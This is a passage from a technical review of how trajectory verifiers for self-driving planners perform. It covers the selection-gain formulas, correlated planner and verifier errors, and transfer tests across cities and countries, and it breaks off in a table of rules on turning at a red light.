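Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* for programs that search for good machine-learning code. They point out that it is the breeder's equation from genetics, which predicts how much a herd improves when a breeder keeps the best-looking animals. They state it for correlations from 0 to 1, but the proof also works for negative ones. The value of m(N) is about 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen.

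Lee and colleagues also show that, under the same assumptions, the verifier correctly orders a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of all pairs of plans. The table gives the results of both formulas for three correlations.

| Correlation r | Pairs in the right order | Gain with 4 candidates | Gain with 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.9σ | 1.6σ |
| 0.45 | 65% | 0.5σ | 0.8σ |
| −0.3 | 40% | −0.3σ | −0.5σ |

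If plan quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, a verifier whose scores correlate with quality at r = 0.9 picks a plan about 16 points better than average from sixteen candidates. If r falls to 0.45 in a new city, the gain halves to about 8 points. At r = −0.3, the chosen plan is about 5 points worse than average, and adding candidates increases the loss.

Adding candidates does little to compensate for a weaker verifier because m(N) grows so slowly. To make up for a fall in r from 0.9 to 0.45, the system would need about 3,000 candidates instead of sixteen. Bao and colleagues' results on Waymo data show similar diminishing returns. For the Cosmos-Reason2 planner, displacement error was 2.06 metres with the default plan, 1.86 with four additional samples, 1.78 with eight and 1.73 with sixteen. Across their three planners, sixteen samples made planning more than four times slower, and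 they say this setting is not meant for real-time use.

### Random error and systematic preference

If the error e_k is random and unrelated to quality, with a spread of σ_e, then

r = σ / √(σ² + σ_e²)

This gives r = 0.9 when the error's spread is about half that of quality, and r = 0.45 when the error's spread is about twice that of quality. More random error moves the gain towards zero, where the choice is no better than drawing a plan at random, but it never makes r negative. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) uses the same model for a robot's verifier and finds that, once the noise is large, doubling it roughly halves the benefit.

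An experiment with mathematics problems shows how quickly a verifier's errors can erase its benefit. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested a language model that answered 20.9% of the problems correctly. A perfect verifier choosing among 32 answers per problem raised this to 77.2%. When the researchers flipped 10% of the verifier's verdicts at random, accuracy fell to 53.1%. With 30% flipped it was 28.7%, and with half flipped it was 21.1%, about the same as without a verifier but not lower.

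Selection does worse than a random draw only if the verifier's errors favour bad plans. In the normal model, r is negative only if the error rises, on average, by more than one point for each point a plan gets worse. A blurred image is unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, but a rule learned from another country's driving data could.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a verifier trained only in right-hand traffic scores sixteen plans for a two-way street in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Eight of the plans are on the left and eight are on the right. Being on the right lowers a plan's true quality by 4 points, but the verifier overrates every such plan by 6, so plans on the wrong side score 2 points higher on average. Plans on each side also differ in other ways, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the verifier judges those differences perfectly. The correlation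 between score and quality is still about −0.3, and the top-scoring plan is almost always on the wrong side. A verifier can therefore make a dangerous choice even when it is wrong about only one rule.

These gains and losses are relative to a random candidate, but in a real system the verifier's choice replaces the planner's default plan, which is often better than a typical sample. In Bao and colleagues' NAVSIM experiment, even the most likely of the sixteen samples scored 0.8 to 1.1 PDMS points below the default plan, depending on the planner. If the default is 0.8σ better than the average candidate, a verifier with r = 0.45 roughly breaks even when it chooses among sixteen. Any further drop in r makes the car drive worse than it would without a verifier, even if the errors are random. Requiring a candidate to outscore the default plan by a margin limits this damage.

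### Limits of the normal model

Driving scores are not normally distributed. Because a single serious violation can bring PDMS to zero, the candidates in a scene may split into a cluster at zero and another near full marks. The Singapore example also has two clusters, and there the formula overstates the harm: it predicts a loss of about 1.2 points relative to the average candidate, but the actual loss is about 0.6. The chosen plan loses 2 points for being on the wrong side and gains back about 1.4 for being the best of eight such plans.

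The candidates' scores may also not be independent, because Sample-and-Verify compares each candidate with the others, and one unusual plan can change all the scores. The correlation r may also vary from scene to scene, so its average can be good even when r is negative in a few kinds of scene.

Tests on video-generation models partly support the formula. Under its assumptions, the correlation r equals the share of the possible gain that the verifier achieves. In *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*, Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026) found that r explained 63% of the variation in that share. When they estimated r from other groups of scenes, their predictions of the share were off by 0.07 on average. When they estimated it from other video generators, the average error was 0.15, so r transferred less well between generators than between groups of scenes.

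*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a case where the formula fails badly. Some language-model judges had a linear correlation of only about 0.12 with true quality, yet achieved 74% of the benefit of a perfect verifier when choosing among 32 candidates. They ranked the best answers well, although their scores did not rise in proportion to quality. Predictions based on rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, had a median error of 4.1% on the same data.

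According to the formula, more candidates always help when r is positive. But ZTRS, the trajectory scorer tested in HUGSIM, chose worse plans from 16,384 trajectories than from 8,192 in NAVSIM's synthetic scenes. A few plans with scores that were far too high could explain this, because choosing the highest score tends to select them. Such large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. The formula is therefore useful for showing the effect of a loss of correlation, but it can't replace measuring the chosen plans.

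### When planner and verifier fail together

A gate has to catch the errors that its own planner makes. The share of scenes in which a bad plan gets through is

P(planner errs) × P(verifier misses the error, given that the planner errs)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a planner errs in 2% of scenes and the verifier misses 10% of those errors. Bad plans then get through in 0.2% of scenes. Now suppose that both models learned from the same recordings, so the verifier often overlooks the same unfamiliar vehicles as the planner. If the verifier therefore misses 60% of the planner's errors, bad plans get through in 1.2% of scenes. If the new conditions also triple the planner's error rate to 6%, bad plans get through in 3.6% of scenes, 18 times the original rate.

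A gate also becomes less reliable when good candidates are scarce, even if the gate itself hasn't changed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a verifier by the share τ of good candidates that it accepts and the share f of bad ones. If a share p of candidates is good, the probability that an accepted candidate is good is

p × τ / (p × τ + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose the gate accepts 95% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. An accepted plan is then good 99% of the time when nine in ten candidates are good, but only 51% of the time when one in ten is. In a difficult scene where few candidates are good, a system that keeps drawing new plans until the gate accepts one could therefore end up with a bad plan about half the time.

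Shared training data worsen the problem because f then depends on which errors the planner makes. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyses this problem for language models and argues that developers must measure false acceptances on the generator's own errors. A verifier can be excellent at spotting artificial errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. Han cites a test in which fourteen open language models, when checking their own work, missed an average of 64.5% of their errors, although they caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

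Adding a second verifier helps less when both tend to miss the same errors. If each of two verifiers misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, 9% of errors get past both. With a correlation of 0.3 between their verdicts on bad answers, Han's model gives 15.3%. With five such verifiers, he calculates that assuming independence understates the failure rate by a factor of about twenty. His results are theoretical and use synthetic data. He proposes changing the model family, the type of input or the source of evidence, because more verifiers of the same kind add little.

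The evidence from driving concerns perception systems. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found that simple neural networks using data from the same sensor do not, in general, make weakly correlated errors. It did not test networks using different sensors, but says that their errors can't be assumed to be independent either. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that the two sensors' errors are still likely to be nearly independent when missed obstacles and phantom obstacles are considered separately. Under this assumption, developers can validate the sensing system with far less than the billion hours of driving they would otherwise need.

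Under distribution shift, such as on the first snowy day or in a city with unfamiliar vehicles, perception failures may be common and may affect the planner and the verifier in the same scenes. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) assumed that the driving policy fails at least as often after a perception failure as after a correct detection. Joint failures still contributed little to accidents in its intersection simulation because perception failures were rare, a condition that distribution shift undermines.

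A verifier trained on the same NAVSIM recordings as its planner is more likely to share the planner's errors in unfamiliar conditions than one with different sensors or training data. Sample-and-Verify uses no images, so it can't repeat the planner's errors in interpreting them, but it can't correct those errors either.

### Misreading the scene and misjudging the plan

A verifier that works from camera images has to do two things. It must work out where the road and the other vehicles are, and it must judge whether the plan is safe given that layout. If its score is wrong, an outsider usually cannot tell which of the two went wrong. Yu, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReferee*, separated them by learning only the first and leaving the second to a fixed rule. Their system works as follows:

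1. A perception network uses five front-camera frames to predict a map of the drivable area and nine maps of vehicle positions, one for the present and one for each half-second of the next four seconds.
2. A program simulates the car following the plan, using the same vehicle model as NAVSIM's evaluator.
3. At each simulated position, it looks up the car's four corners and its centre on the maps, whose cells are 0.4 metres wide. It counts the positions where a point is off the road or inside another vehicle, and records the smallest clearance along the way.
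4. If the default plan has a violation, or a clearance of 0.4 metres or less, the planner draws a second plan. This replaces the default if it has fewer violations or, when the counts are equal, at least 0.4 metres more clearance.

To test whether learning the verdict would help, Yu and colleagues trained a verifier on 66,385 labelled candidates and gave it the same predicted maps, trajectories and motion data as the rule. The learned version scored 0.01 EPDMS points lower, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.14, and the two chose the same plan in 83.4% of scenes. That interval is wide compared with the rule's gain of only 0.30 points over the planner without a verifier. The result shows no advantage for learning the verdict, but either version could still be modestly better.

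The learned verifier's gains also depended on the amount of training data. In a separate comparison, with a second plan drawn in every scene, it gained nothing when trained on 5% of the labelled candidates, 0.17 points with a quarter and 0.27 with all of them. The rule gained 0.35 points without any labelled candidates. For collisions and road edges in NAVSIM's cities, a developer who has the map seems to lose nothing by computing the verdict with a rule instead of learning it.

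A computed verdict can still be wrong. Yu and colleagues gave the rule the true map and compared its verdicts with those of NAVSIM's official evaluator on 5,300 trajectories from the 1,060 test scenes in which their planner had scored zero. The two agreed in 91.0% of cases, compared with 73.5% for always guessing "safe". When the rule flagged a plan as leaving the road, it was right 99.5% of the time, but it missed 37% of the actual road-edge violations and 21% of the collisions. It misses violations partly because it checks five points on a coarse grid, while the evaluator uses exact shapes. The rule missed these errors by the planner in familiar cities and with a perfect map, though the scenes were unusually difficult.

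The predicted map adds further error. Across all the test scenes, the default plan's clearance from the road edge differed by an average of 0.502 metres between the predicted and true maps. That is more than the 0.4 metres that trigger an alarm or justify a change of plan. A car about to touch the kerb could appear to have half a metre to spare and trigger no alarm. The average includes wide roads, where half a metre makes no difference, so it doesn't give the error in tight spots, where it matters most.

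Yu and colleagues reduce the effect of map errors by comparing plans on the same predicted map. In the score model, this cancels the error that the plans share. If the predicted road is half a metre too wide on both sides, two plans near its edges gain the same false clearance and keep their order. If the predicted road is half a metre too far to the right, a plan near the right edge gains clearance and one near the left edge loses it, so the order can change. The alarm compares a single plan with a fixed threshold, so even the shared error does not cancel.

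Out of 12,146 scenes, choosing plans this way corrected serious failures in 53 and introduced new ones in nine. Most of the new failures came from wrong maps. Yu and colleagues also used the rule with true maps during training to show the planner which of its own plans were better. This training gained 0.92 EPDMS points, three times as much as checking plans while driving. After it, checking with predicted maps no longer brought a measurable gain, but checking with true maps still added 0.08 points. The remaining errors therefore come mainly from misreading the scene.

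### Why a fixed rule can fail in a new country

The rule that no corner of the car may leave the road is as valid in rural Portugal as in Boston, but the verifier checks it against a map from a network trained in four cities. If the network's output is wrong, the verifier can calculate correctly and still accept a bad plan. Suppose that roads in the new country have a soft verge instead of a kerb, and that the network marks the verge as road. A plan that puts two wheels in the mud then passes the check. Similarly, if the network fails to recognise a three-wheeled taxi, the space the taxi occupies appears empty, and a plan that drives into it passes with plenty of clearance.

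*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) notes that monitors based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for safe distances between vehicles, also rely on the output of a perception system. The paper proposes a separate monitor that checks the sensors and whether their data is plausible. If this monitor finds a doubtful value, the planning monitor can assume the worst case for it. This helps with errors that look implausible, but a muddy verge marked as road may look plausible.

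DriveReferee's planner and perception network can also fail together, because they use the same front camera and learned from the same NAVSIM training scenes. If the planner treats a verge as road, the map used to check the plan may show it as road too.

Keeping the perception network separate from the rule still helps when a system moves to a new country, because developers can compare predicted maps with surveyed ones without rating any plans, and can retrain the network without changing the rule. Yu and colleagues tested DriveReferee only on NAVSIM, so it is unknown how large its map errors would be elsewhere. Better maps would not be enough to prevent every wrong choice, because the rule, like PDMS, does not check traffic lights or driving direction.

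## New cities and the other side of the road

A car moved to a new city may encounter traffic on the other side of the road, narrower lanes, unfamiliar junctions and markings, more parked vehicles and busier streets. Most evidence on such moves comes from tests of planners, because driving verifiers have not been tested this way. One study comes closer to testing a verifier, since it tested methods for choosing among candidate trajectories in unfamiliar areas of Japan.

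### How each difference could mislead a verifier

The effects described here are inferences from how verifiers work. Nobody has measured them on a verifier.

The driving side determines which turns cross oncoming traffic. In Boston, left turns do, while in Singapore, right turns do. If a verifier has learned from American recordings that right turns rarely need a gap in traffic, it could approve a right turn in Singapore that cuts in front of an oncoming car.

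Narrow lanes leave less room for fixed safety margins. DriveReferee, which checks plans against a predicted map, raises an alarm when a plan's clearance is 0.4 metres or less. Suppose parked cars leave a 2.8-metre gap for a car that is 2 metres wide. Even a centred plan has only 0.4 metres on each side, so every plan through the gap triggers the alarm.

Junction layout matters most where the correct path has an unusual shape. At a roundabout, a driver who wants to go straight on has to steer to one side first. Sample-and-Verify uses no images and scores plans largely by how well they continue the car's motion, so it might rank a plan that heads straight for the central island above the correct one.

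Road markings can also mean different things. The line between opposing directions is yellow in the United States and normally white in Germany. A verifier that relies on the colour could mistake the oncoming lane for a second lane in the car's own direction.

If a parked van blocks the lane, the only way past may be through the oncoming lane. A verifier trained on few examples of this manoeuvre may treat it as wrong-way driving and score it below waiting behind the van. Dense traffic creates a similar problem. PDMS penalises any plan that comes within one second of a collision, and people on a crowded street may routinely pass that close.

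A verifier that misreads the driving side, junctions or road markings could accept dangerous plans. Narrow gaps, parked vehicles and crowds are more likely to make it reject good ones.

### From Boston to Singapore and back

The most detailed test of geography is *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026), from New York University. The team trained planners on recordings from one city and tested them in others without further training. On the nuScenes dataset, they used LAW, a camera-based planner that learns to predict both a path and its own internal representation of the upcoming scene. The Boston training set had 390 scenes (about 2.1 hours of driving), and the Singapore set had 310 (about 1.7 hours).

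The researchers kept the planner the same and varied the network that processes its images. The standard choice was a Swin Transformer pretrained to classify labelled photographs. The alternatives included networks with self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without labels. I-JEPA, for instance, learns to predict an abstract description of the hidden parts of an image. The table gives displacement errors in metres, averaged over three seconds, for four of the 19 configurations.

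| Image network | Boston to Boston | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin Transformer | 0.60 | 5.86 | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes pretraining, wide images, frozen | 0.79 | 0.95 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| I-JEPA, nuScenes pretraining, square images, fine-tuned | 0.63 | 3.93 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| DINOv2, general pretraining, fine-tuned | 2.38 | 3.50 | 3.69 | 3.80 |

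With the Swin network, moving from Boston to Singapore raised the error almost tenfold and the collision rate of the planned paths from 0.32% to 6.19%. Moving from Singapore to Boston raised the error only from 0.87 to 1.11 metres and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.62%.

Driving on the wrong side cannot by itself explain an error this large. In Singapore, the Boston-trained planner was already 3.55 metres off after one second. A planner that got the speed right but headed for the wrong lane would start near the human driver's path and drift away from it. Even a car braking at 2 metres per second squared while the human driver holds a steady speed is only 1 metre behind after one second. The planned speed was therefore probably wrong from the start, although Naeinian and colleagues do not split the error into forward and sideways parts. Sample-and-Verify might catch a mistake like this,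 but only if at least one candidate had a sensible speed.

Self-supervised pretraining helped a lot, but each version helped in only one direction. When the planner was trained in Boston, the I-JEPA network with wide images cut the error in Singapore to 0.95 metres and the collision rate to 0.49%. When the planner was trained in Singapore, the same network did badly in both cities. With square images, the planner trained only in Singapore matched the Boston-trained planner in Boston, but the one trained in Boston was off by 3.93 metres in Singapore. None of the 19 configurations kept the error below 3 metres in both directions.

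Some of these figures may reflect failed training runs more than geography. Image networks without pretraining had errors between 3.6 and 3.8 metres in five of nine tests, and many of the bad results elsewhere in the study are close to those values. Every result comes from a single run, so the study can't show how much results would vary between runs.

The test city may also not have been entirely new to the pretrained versions. Naeinian and colleagues do not mention leaving it out when they pretrained networks on nuScenes. If they used the full set, the image network had already learned from the streets where they later tested the planner, though without any labels or recorded paths.

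### How error ratios mislead

Naeinian and colleagues summarise each transfer by dividing the displacement error in the new city by the error in the training city. For the Swin network, this ratio is 9.77 from Boston to Singapore and 1.28 from Singapore to Boston. A ratio near 1 can mean that a planner transfers well or that it is equally poor in both cities. The DINOv2 network in the table has a Singapore-to-Boston ratio of 1.03 because its error is 3.69 metres in Singapore and 3.80 in Boston. The ratio does not reflect the rise in its collision rate from 3.90% in Singapore to 6.80% in Boston.

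The ratio also confuses the effect of moving with the difficulty of the two cities. Singapore seems to be harder, since the Swin planner trained and tested there had an error of 0.87 metres, compared with 0.60 for its counterpart in Boston. It is fairer to compare two planners in the same test city:

- In Singapore, the Boston-trained planner's error was 6.7 times that of the planner trained there (5.86 against 0.87 metres).
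- In Boston, the Singapore-trained planner's error was 1.9 times that of the planner trained there (1.11 against 0.60 metres).

Transfer from Boston to Singapore is still much worse than the reverse, but the Singapore-trained planner now has 85% more error in Boston than a local one, rather than the 28% the published ratio suggests.

When a planner's error rate is very small in its training city, the ratio between its error rates in a new city and the training city can be almost meaningless. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, trained another planner, SparseDrive, only on Boston. Its collision rate was 0.01% in Boston and 0.51% in Holland Village, a district of Singapore. This 51-fold increase is far larger than LAW's 19-fold increase, yet LAW's collision rate in Singapore was twelve times higher than SparseDrive's.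 The ratio is also sensitive to rounding, because a rate printed as 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the true increase could be anywhere from 34-fold to 102-fold.

The New York University study also reports inconsistent figures. Its abstract gives the collision ratio as 19.43, but its table gives 19.34, which is 6.19 divided by 0.32. The discrepancy is larger for the study's best result, I-JEPA with wide images. The main table gives a Boston error of 0.79 metres, while the supplement gives 1.38. The Singapore-to-Boston ratio is 1.20 with the first figure and 0.69 with the second, which would mean that the planner drove better in Singapore than in its home city of Boston. Both tables give the Singapore error as 0.95 metres, so this absolute error is more dependable than the ratio.

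### Four cities on NAVSIM

Naeinian and colleagues trained TransFuser, a planner that combines cameras with lidar, on NAVSIM. Las Vegas supplies 72.7 hours of the training data, Boston 12.1, Pittsburgh 9.7 and Singapore 5.8. The table gives the planner's PDMS with ResNet34, a standard image network.

| Trained in | Tested in Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four cities | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |
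| Las Vegas | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |

Every version of the planner scored lowest in Singapore, and the version trained there had the lowest Singapore score of all. A shortage of training data could explain that result, but left-hand traffic can't. Training on all four cities raised the Singapore score from 41.0 to 59.9, even though all the added recordings show right-hand traffic. The Pittsburgh score also rose, from 52.9 with local data alone to 75.7 with all four cities.

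These NAVSIM scores suggest that transfer from Singapore to Boston is harder than the reverse, although Naeinian and colleagues conclude that Boston to Singapore is consistently the harder direction. In Boston, the Singapore-trained planner scored 27.8 points less than the local one. In Singapore, the Boston-trained planner scored slightly more than the local one, 41.5 to 41.0. Singapore's test data cover only 1.1 hours from 13 recordings, so small differences there mean little.

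The results also depend on the choice of image network. With MAE, a self-supervised network that learns to fill in missing parts of an image, one planner trained in Singapore scored 58.2 there, at least 11 points more than the same planner scored there after training in any of the American cities. But in Boston the Singapore-trained version scored only 24.7, while the version trained in Las Vegas scored 67.0. Something particular to Singapore, possibly the driving side, clearly affects that planner. The shortage of data may mask the same effect in the ResNet34 results.

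Naeinian and colleagues report that self-supervised pretraining helped most when the planner had no lidar. Without lidar, MAE networks pretrained on nuScenes raised the average PDMS in unfamiliar cities by more than 4 points after training in Boston, Pittsburgh or Las Vegas, and by about 3 points after training in Singapore. With lidar, the gains were smaller and less consistent.

A verifier trained on NAVSIM learns from the same unequal mix of cities. If it behaves like these planners, its scores will be least reliable in Singapore, even though its training data includes Singapore, and a benchmark-wide average would not show this.

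### Smaller gaps with other planners

Other studies found much smaller losses when planners trained in Boston were tested in Singapore. Fang and colleagues' SparseDrive had an error of 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three Singapore districts. *RoCA* (2025) tested a version of SparseDrive only on scenes where the car has to turn. The planner's error was similar in both directions, at 1.06 metres from Boston to Singapore and 1.01 metres from Singapore to Boston. Part of the increase for Fang and colleagues' planner probably reflects Singapore's harder streets, because LAW also had a larger error there even when it had trained on local data.

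LAW and SparseDrive had nearly the same error in Boston, so the gap between 5.86 and about 1.1 metres in Singapore calls for an explanation. Several are plausible:

- *Architecture and map supervision.* SparseDrive learns to locate vehicles and lane boundaries from labelled examples before it learns to plan. LAW can learn without such labels, so it may rely more on the general look of Boston's streets.
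- *Speed and navigation input.* LAW's large error after only one second suggests that it misjudged the car's speed. A planner that makes good use of the measured speed should avoid this mistake in any city, and a clear command to turn left or right removes some of the remaining uncertainty.
- *Training length.* Naeinian and colleagues trained LAW for 12 passes over the data. Fang and colleagues trained SparseDrive for 100 passes in its first stage and 10 in its second.
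- *Chance.* The LAW figure comes from one run, and another run might have transferred better.

The misjudged speed seems the most likely cause, because the other differences do not readily explain such a large error after one second. However, no study has changed these factors one at a time. The tenfold increase is therefore a result for one planner with one image network, not a measure of the effect of changing sides of the road.

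A new dataset can cover the same cities as the training data. *DriveWLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner on NAVSIM and describes its results on nuScenes as zero-shot. NAVSIM also includes data from both nuScenes cities, so the test covers new recordings and a different camera set-up but no new city.

### Appearance and road layout

In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the CityTransfer benchmark from nuScenes to test how well driving models transfer from Singapore to Boston. They trained three separate models on all the Singapore scenes and tested them on all the Boston scenes. One model detects objects, another draws a map of the surroundings from camera images, and the third, UniAD, does the planning. As a reference, they trained the same models on both cities.

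| Test in Boston | Trained on both cities | Singapore only | Singapore plus CityGen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection (mean average precision) | 16.5 | 10.2 | 13.1 |
| Map accuracy (overlap with the true map, %) | 76.0 | 43.5 | 50.8 |
| Planning error (metres) | 0.871 | 1.045 | 0.984 |
| Collision rate of plans (%) | 0.373 | 0.442 | 0.350 |

Without Boston data, planning error rose by only 20%, while map accuracy fell by more than 40%. Displacement error can therefore look acceptable in a new city even when a mapping model is failing. This mismatch would be especially dangerous for a verifier such as DriveReferee, which depends on its predicted map. That is an inference, since Qian and colleagues did not test a verifier.

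The comparison probably overstates the effect of geography. Singapore supplies 12,435 of the 28,130 training samples, so the reference models trained on more than twice as much data, some of it from Boston. A model trained on an equally large set from Singapore alone would show how much of the loss is due to the city.

CityGen is an image generator that tries to close the gap by giving Singapore's streets the look of Boston. It works in three steps:

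1. A program takes the lanes and the positions of vehicles and pedestrians from a Singapore scene and projects them into each camera's view.
2. A VLM describes the appearance of unlabelled Boston images, including the buildings, plants and light.
3. The generator produces new camera images that keep the Singapore layout but follow the Boston description, so the original labels remain valid.

The models train first on these images and then on real recordings from Singapore. Because the method uses images from Boston, the transfer is not zero-shot. To test whether the Boston style mattered, Qian and colleagues repeated the procedure with descriptions of Singapore. Map accuracy reached only 46.1%, and the planning error rose to 1.169 metres, which is worse than with no generated images.

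CityGen changes the look of a street but not its layout or driving side, so its results give a rough idea of how much appearance matters. It recovered 46% of the lost detection score and 23% of the lost map accuracy, and reversed 35% of the increase in planning error. The remaining losses could come from Boston's road layout and traffic, the smaller amount of real data or flaws in the generated images. The planning figures are also noisy. With half the real training data, the collision rate fell from 0.350% to 0.333% even though the displacement error rose.

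*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) found that adaptation can help planners transfer from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh.

### German cities without cameras

A planner can fail in a new city even with perfect information about the scene. Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shift & Drift* with five planners from nuPlan that receive maps and the exact positions of other road users instead of images. The test used drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco, all with right-hand traffic, so neither the look of the streets nor a change of driving side could cause a failure.

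The researchers converted the recordings to nuPlan's format, cut them into 18-second episodes and chose a moving car in each one for the planner to control. They removed faulty episodes with an automatic check and inspected the rest by hand. That left 1,182 scenarios: 490 from Sindelfingen, 206 from Stuttgart, 205 from Munich, 180 from San Francisco and 101 from Berlin. The table gives nuPlan's closed-loop score, from 0 to 100, in simulations where other road users follow their recorded paths.

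| Planner | nuPlan test | All new cities | Sindelfingen | Munich | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driver | 96.4 | 90.7 | 88.4 | 90.0 | 94.0 |
| CaRL (learns by trial and error) | 93.9 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 57.6 | 86.5 |
| PDM-Closed (fixed rules) | 92.8 | 48.1 | 27.2 | 57.0 | 77.8 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitates humans) | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49.2 | 21.5 | 36.8 |
| PLUTO (imitates humans, adds rules) | 92.9 | 36.7 | 11.9 | 45.6 | 59.5 |
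| PlanTF (imitates humans) | 84.3 | 34.0 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.3 |

The five planners scored within 10 points of each other in familiar cities, but were almost 39 points apart in the new ones. Much of the drop in scores came from cars that hardly moved. PlanTF covered at least a fifth of the human driver's distance in only 52% of the scenarios. PDM-Closed and CaRL both avoided at-fault collisions in 89% of scenarios, but PDM-Closed made only half the human driver's progress, while CaRL made 83%. In one example, most planners failed to pass parked vehicles by using the oncoming lane, but CaRL succeeded.

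The average over all cities hides large differences between them. Diffusion Planner and PLUTO scored almost the same overall, but Diffusion Planner led by 37 points in Sindelfingen and trailed by 24 in Munich. Sindelfingen supplies 41% of the scenarios, so it dominates the average. If each city counted equally, PLUTO would score 46.9 and Diffusion Planner 33.1.

The scores also depended on how the simulator controlled other vehicles. When those vehicles reacted to the car instead of following their recordings, PLUTO's score rose from 36.7 to 63.0, while CaRL's fell slightly, to 70.3. PLUTO is the closest of the five to a planner with a verifier because it refines its learned plans with a rule-based layer. The study did not test PLUTO without that layer in the new cities.

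The most important result for verifiers is that the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 in the new cities under nuPlan's standard thresholds. Canevaro and colleagues attribute this mainly to safe manoeuvres being counted as safety violations, since drivers on crowded streets accept smaller gaps and sometimes leave their lane to let others pass. The human score rose to about 90 after the researchers relaxed several thresholds. They lowered the time-to-collision limit from 1 second to 0.5 and raised the permitted distance off the road from 0.3 metres to 3.

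PDMS uses the same one-second limit. A verifier that predicted PDMS perfectly could therefore reject ordinary driving on a busy German street. More accurate training would not help, because the labels would be wrong there.

With the relaxed thresholds, the benchmark is a weak test of whether planners stay on the road, because the 3-metre tolerance is wider than a car. All five planners passed that check almost perfectly in the new cities. Some of the human "violations" may have come from inaccuracies in the converted maps, in which case drivers in Germany and America differ less than the change in thresholds suggests.

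A separate part of the benchmark adds random errors to the car's steering and acceleration. Under the strongest slowly varying disturbance, Diffusion Planner fell from 89.9 to 52.9 on the nuPlan test, whereas CaRL fell only from 93.9 to 87.1. In the new cities, the same disturbance lowered Diffusion Planner's score from 37.5 to 30.0. This matters for verifiers because they score the planned path, which the car may not follow exactly. A car whose plan leaves 40 centimetres between it and a parked van may still hit the van.

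### Choosing among candidates in unfamiliar areas

The Japanese study by Li, Javanmardi and colleagues tested path selection in new places. Their planner has four sets of add-on weights, called experts, each trained in a different area. For every scene, the planner produces one path with each expert, and a selector chooses among the four. The test areas were a research campus, a suburb and an open park in Aichi Prefecture, none of which had supplied training data.

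Always using the expert from the nearest training area gave an average sideways offset of 13.7 metres. The researchers tested eight other ways of choosing an expert on 24 scenes. None was significantly better, and six were significantly worse. The method most relevant to verifiers scored each path with the planner's own training reward, which covers progress, route alignment, comfort and safety. Its choices had an average offset of 26.6 metres, almost twice that of always using the nearest area's expert.

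That is a measured failure of trajectory scoring in new places, though the reward is a formula, not a learned verifier. The measure of success is also questionable because it records how far a path departs sideways from the starting lane's direction, so a correct turn produces a large offset and a stationary car produces none. Some of the paths the reward preferred may have been better driving than their offsets suggest.

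Even choosing the path with the smallest offset in every scene would have improved the average by only 0.9 metres. By this measure, the nearest expert's path was usually close to the best of the four, while the other experts' paths could be much worse, so a selector could improve the result only slightly but could make it much worse. Most of the error came from the open park, where the nearest expert's offset was 31.9 metres, compared with less than 5 metres in each of the other two areas. Unlike all the training areas, the park lacks paired lanes in opposite directions.

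One selector, a small learned network, matched scenes to experts by features such as lane count, curvature and the speed of nearby vehicles. It distinguished the four training areas perfectly. In the new areas, it assigned most scenes to the expert from a university campus in Tokyo, and the average offset rose to 25.6 metres.

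## Traffic rules and driving customs

A verifier can locate every lane, light and pedestrian correctly and still approve the wrong plan, because the right verdict also depends on the country's traffic law or on what local drivers expect. This is the shift in p(y | x, τ) described at the start. Most of the evidence comes from VLMs that answer questions about traffic scenes, so applying it to verifiers is an inference. The exception is DriveCritic, which compares pairs of trajectories.

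### Turning on a red light

Suppose a car reaches a red light, and its planner proposes to stop at the line, let pedestrians pass and then turn without crossing oncoming traffic (a right turn where traffic keeps right, a left turn where it keeps left). *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the rules in San Francisco and New York City. *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) summarises the rules of six countries for a test of VLMs' knowledge of them. The table combines the rules from both papers.

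| Place | Turn | Rule on red |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Right | Allowed after a full stop, unless a sign forbids it |
| New York City | Right | Forbidden, unless a sign permits it |
| Mainland China | Right | Generally allowed, unless a red arrow, sign or marking forbids it |
| Japan | Left | Forbidden, unless a green arrow permits it |
| UK | Left | Forbidden, unless a separate signal or arrow permits it |
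| Singapore | Left | Forbidden, unless a "Left Turn on Red" sign permits it after a full stop |
| India | Left | Two contradictory entries |

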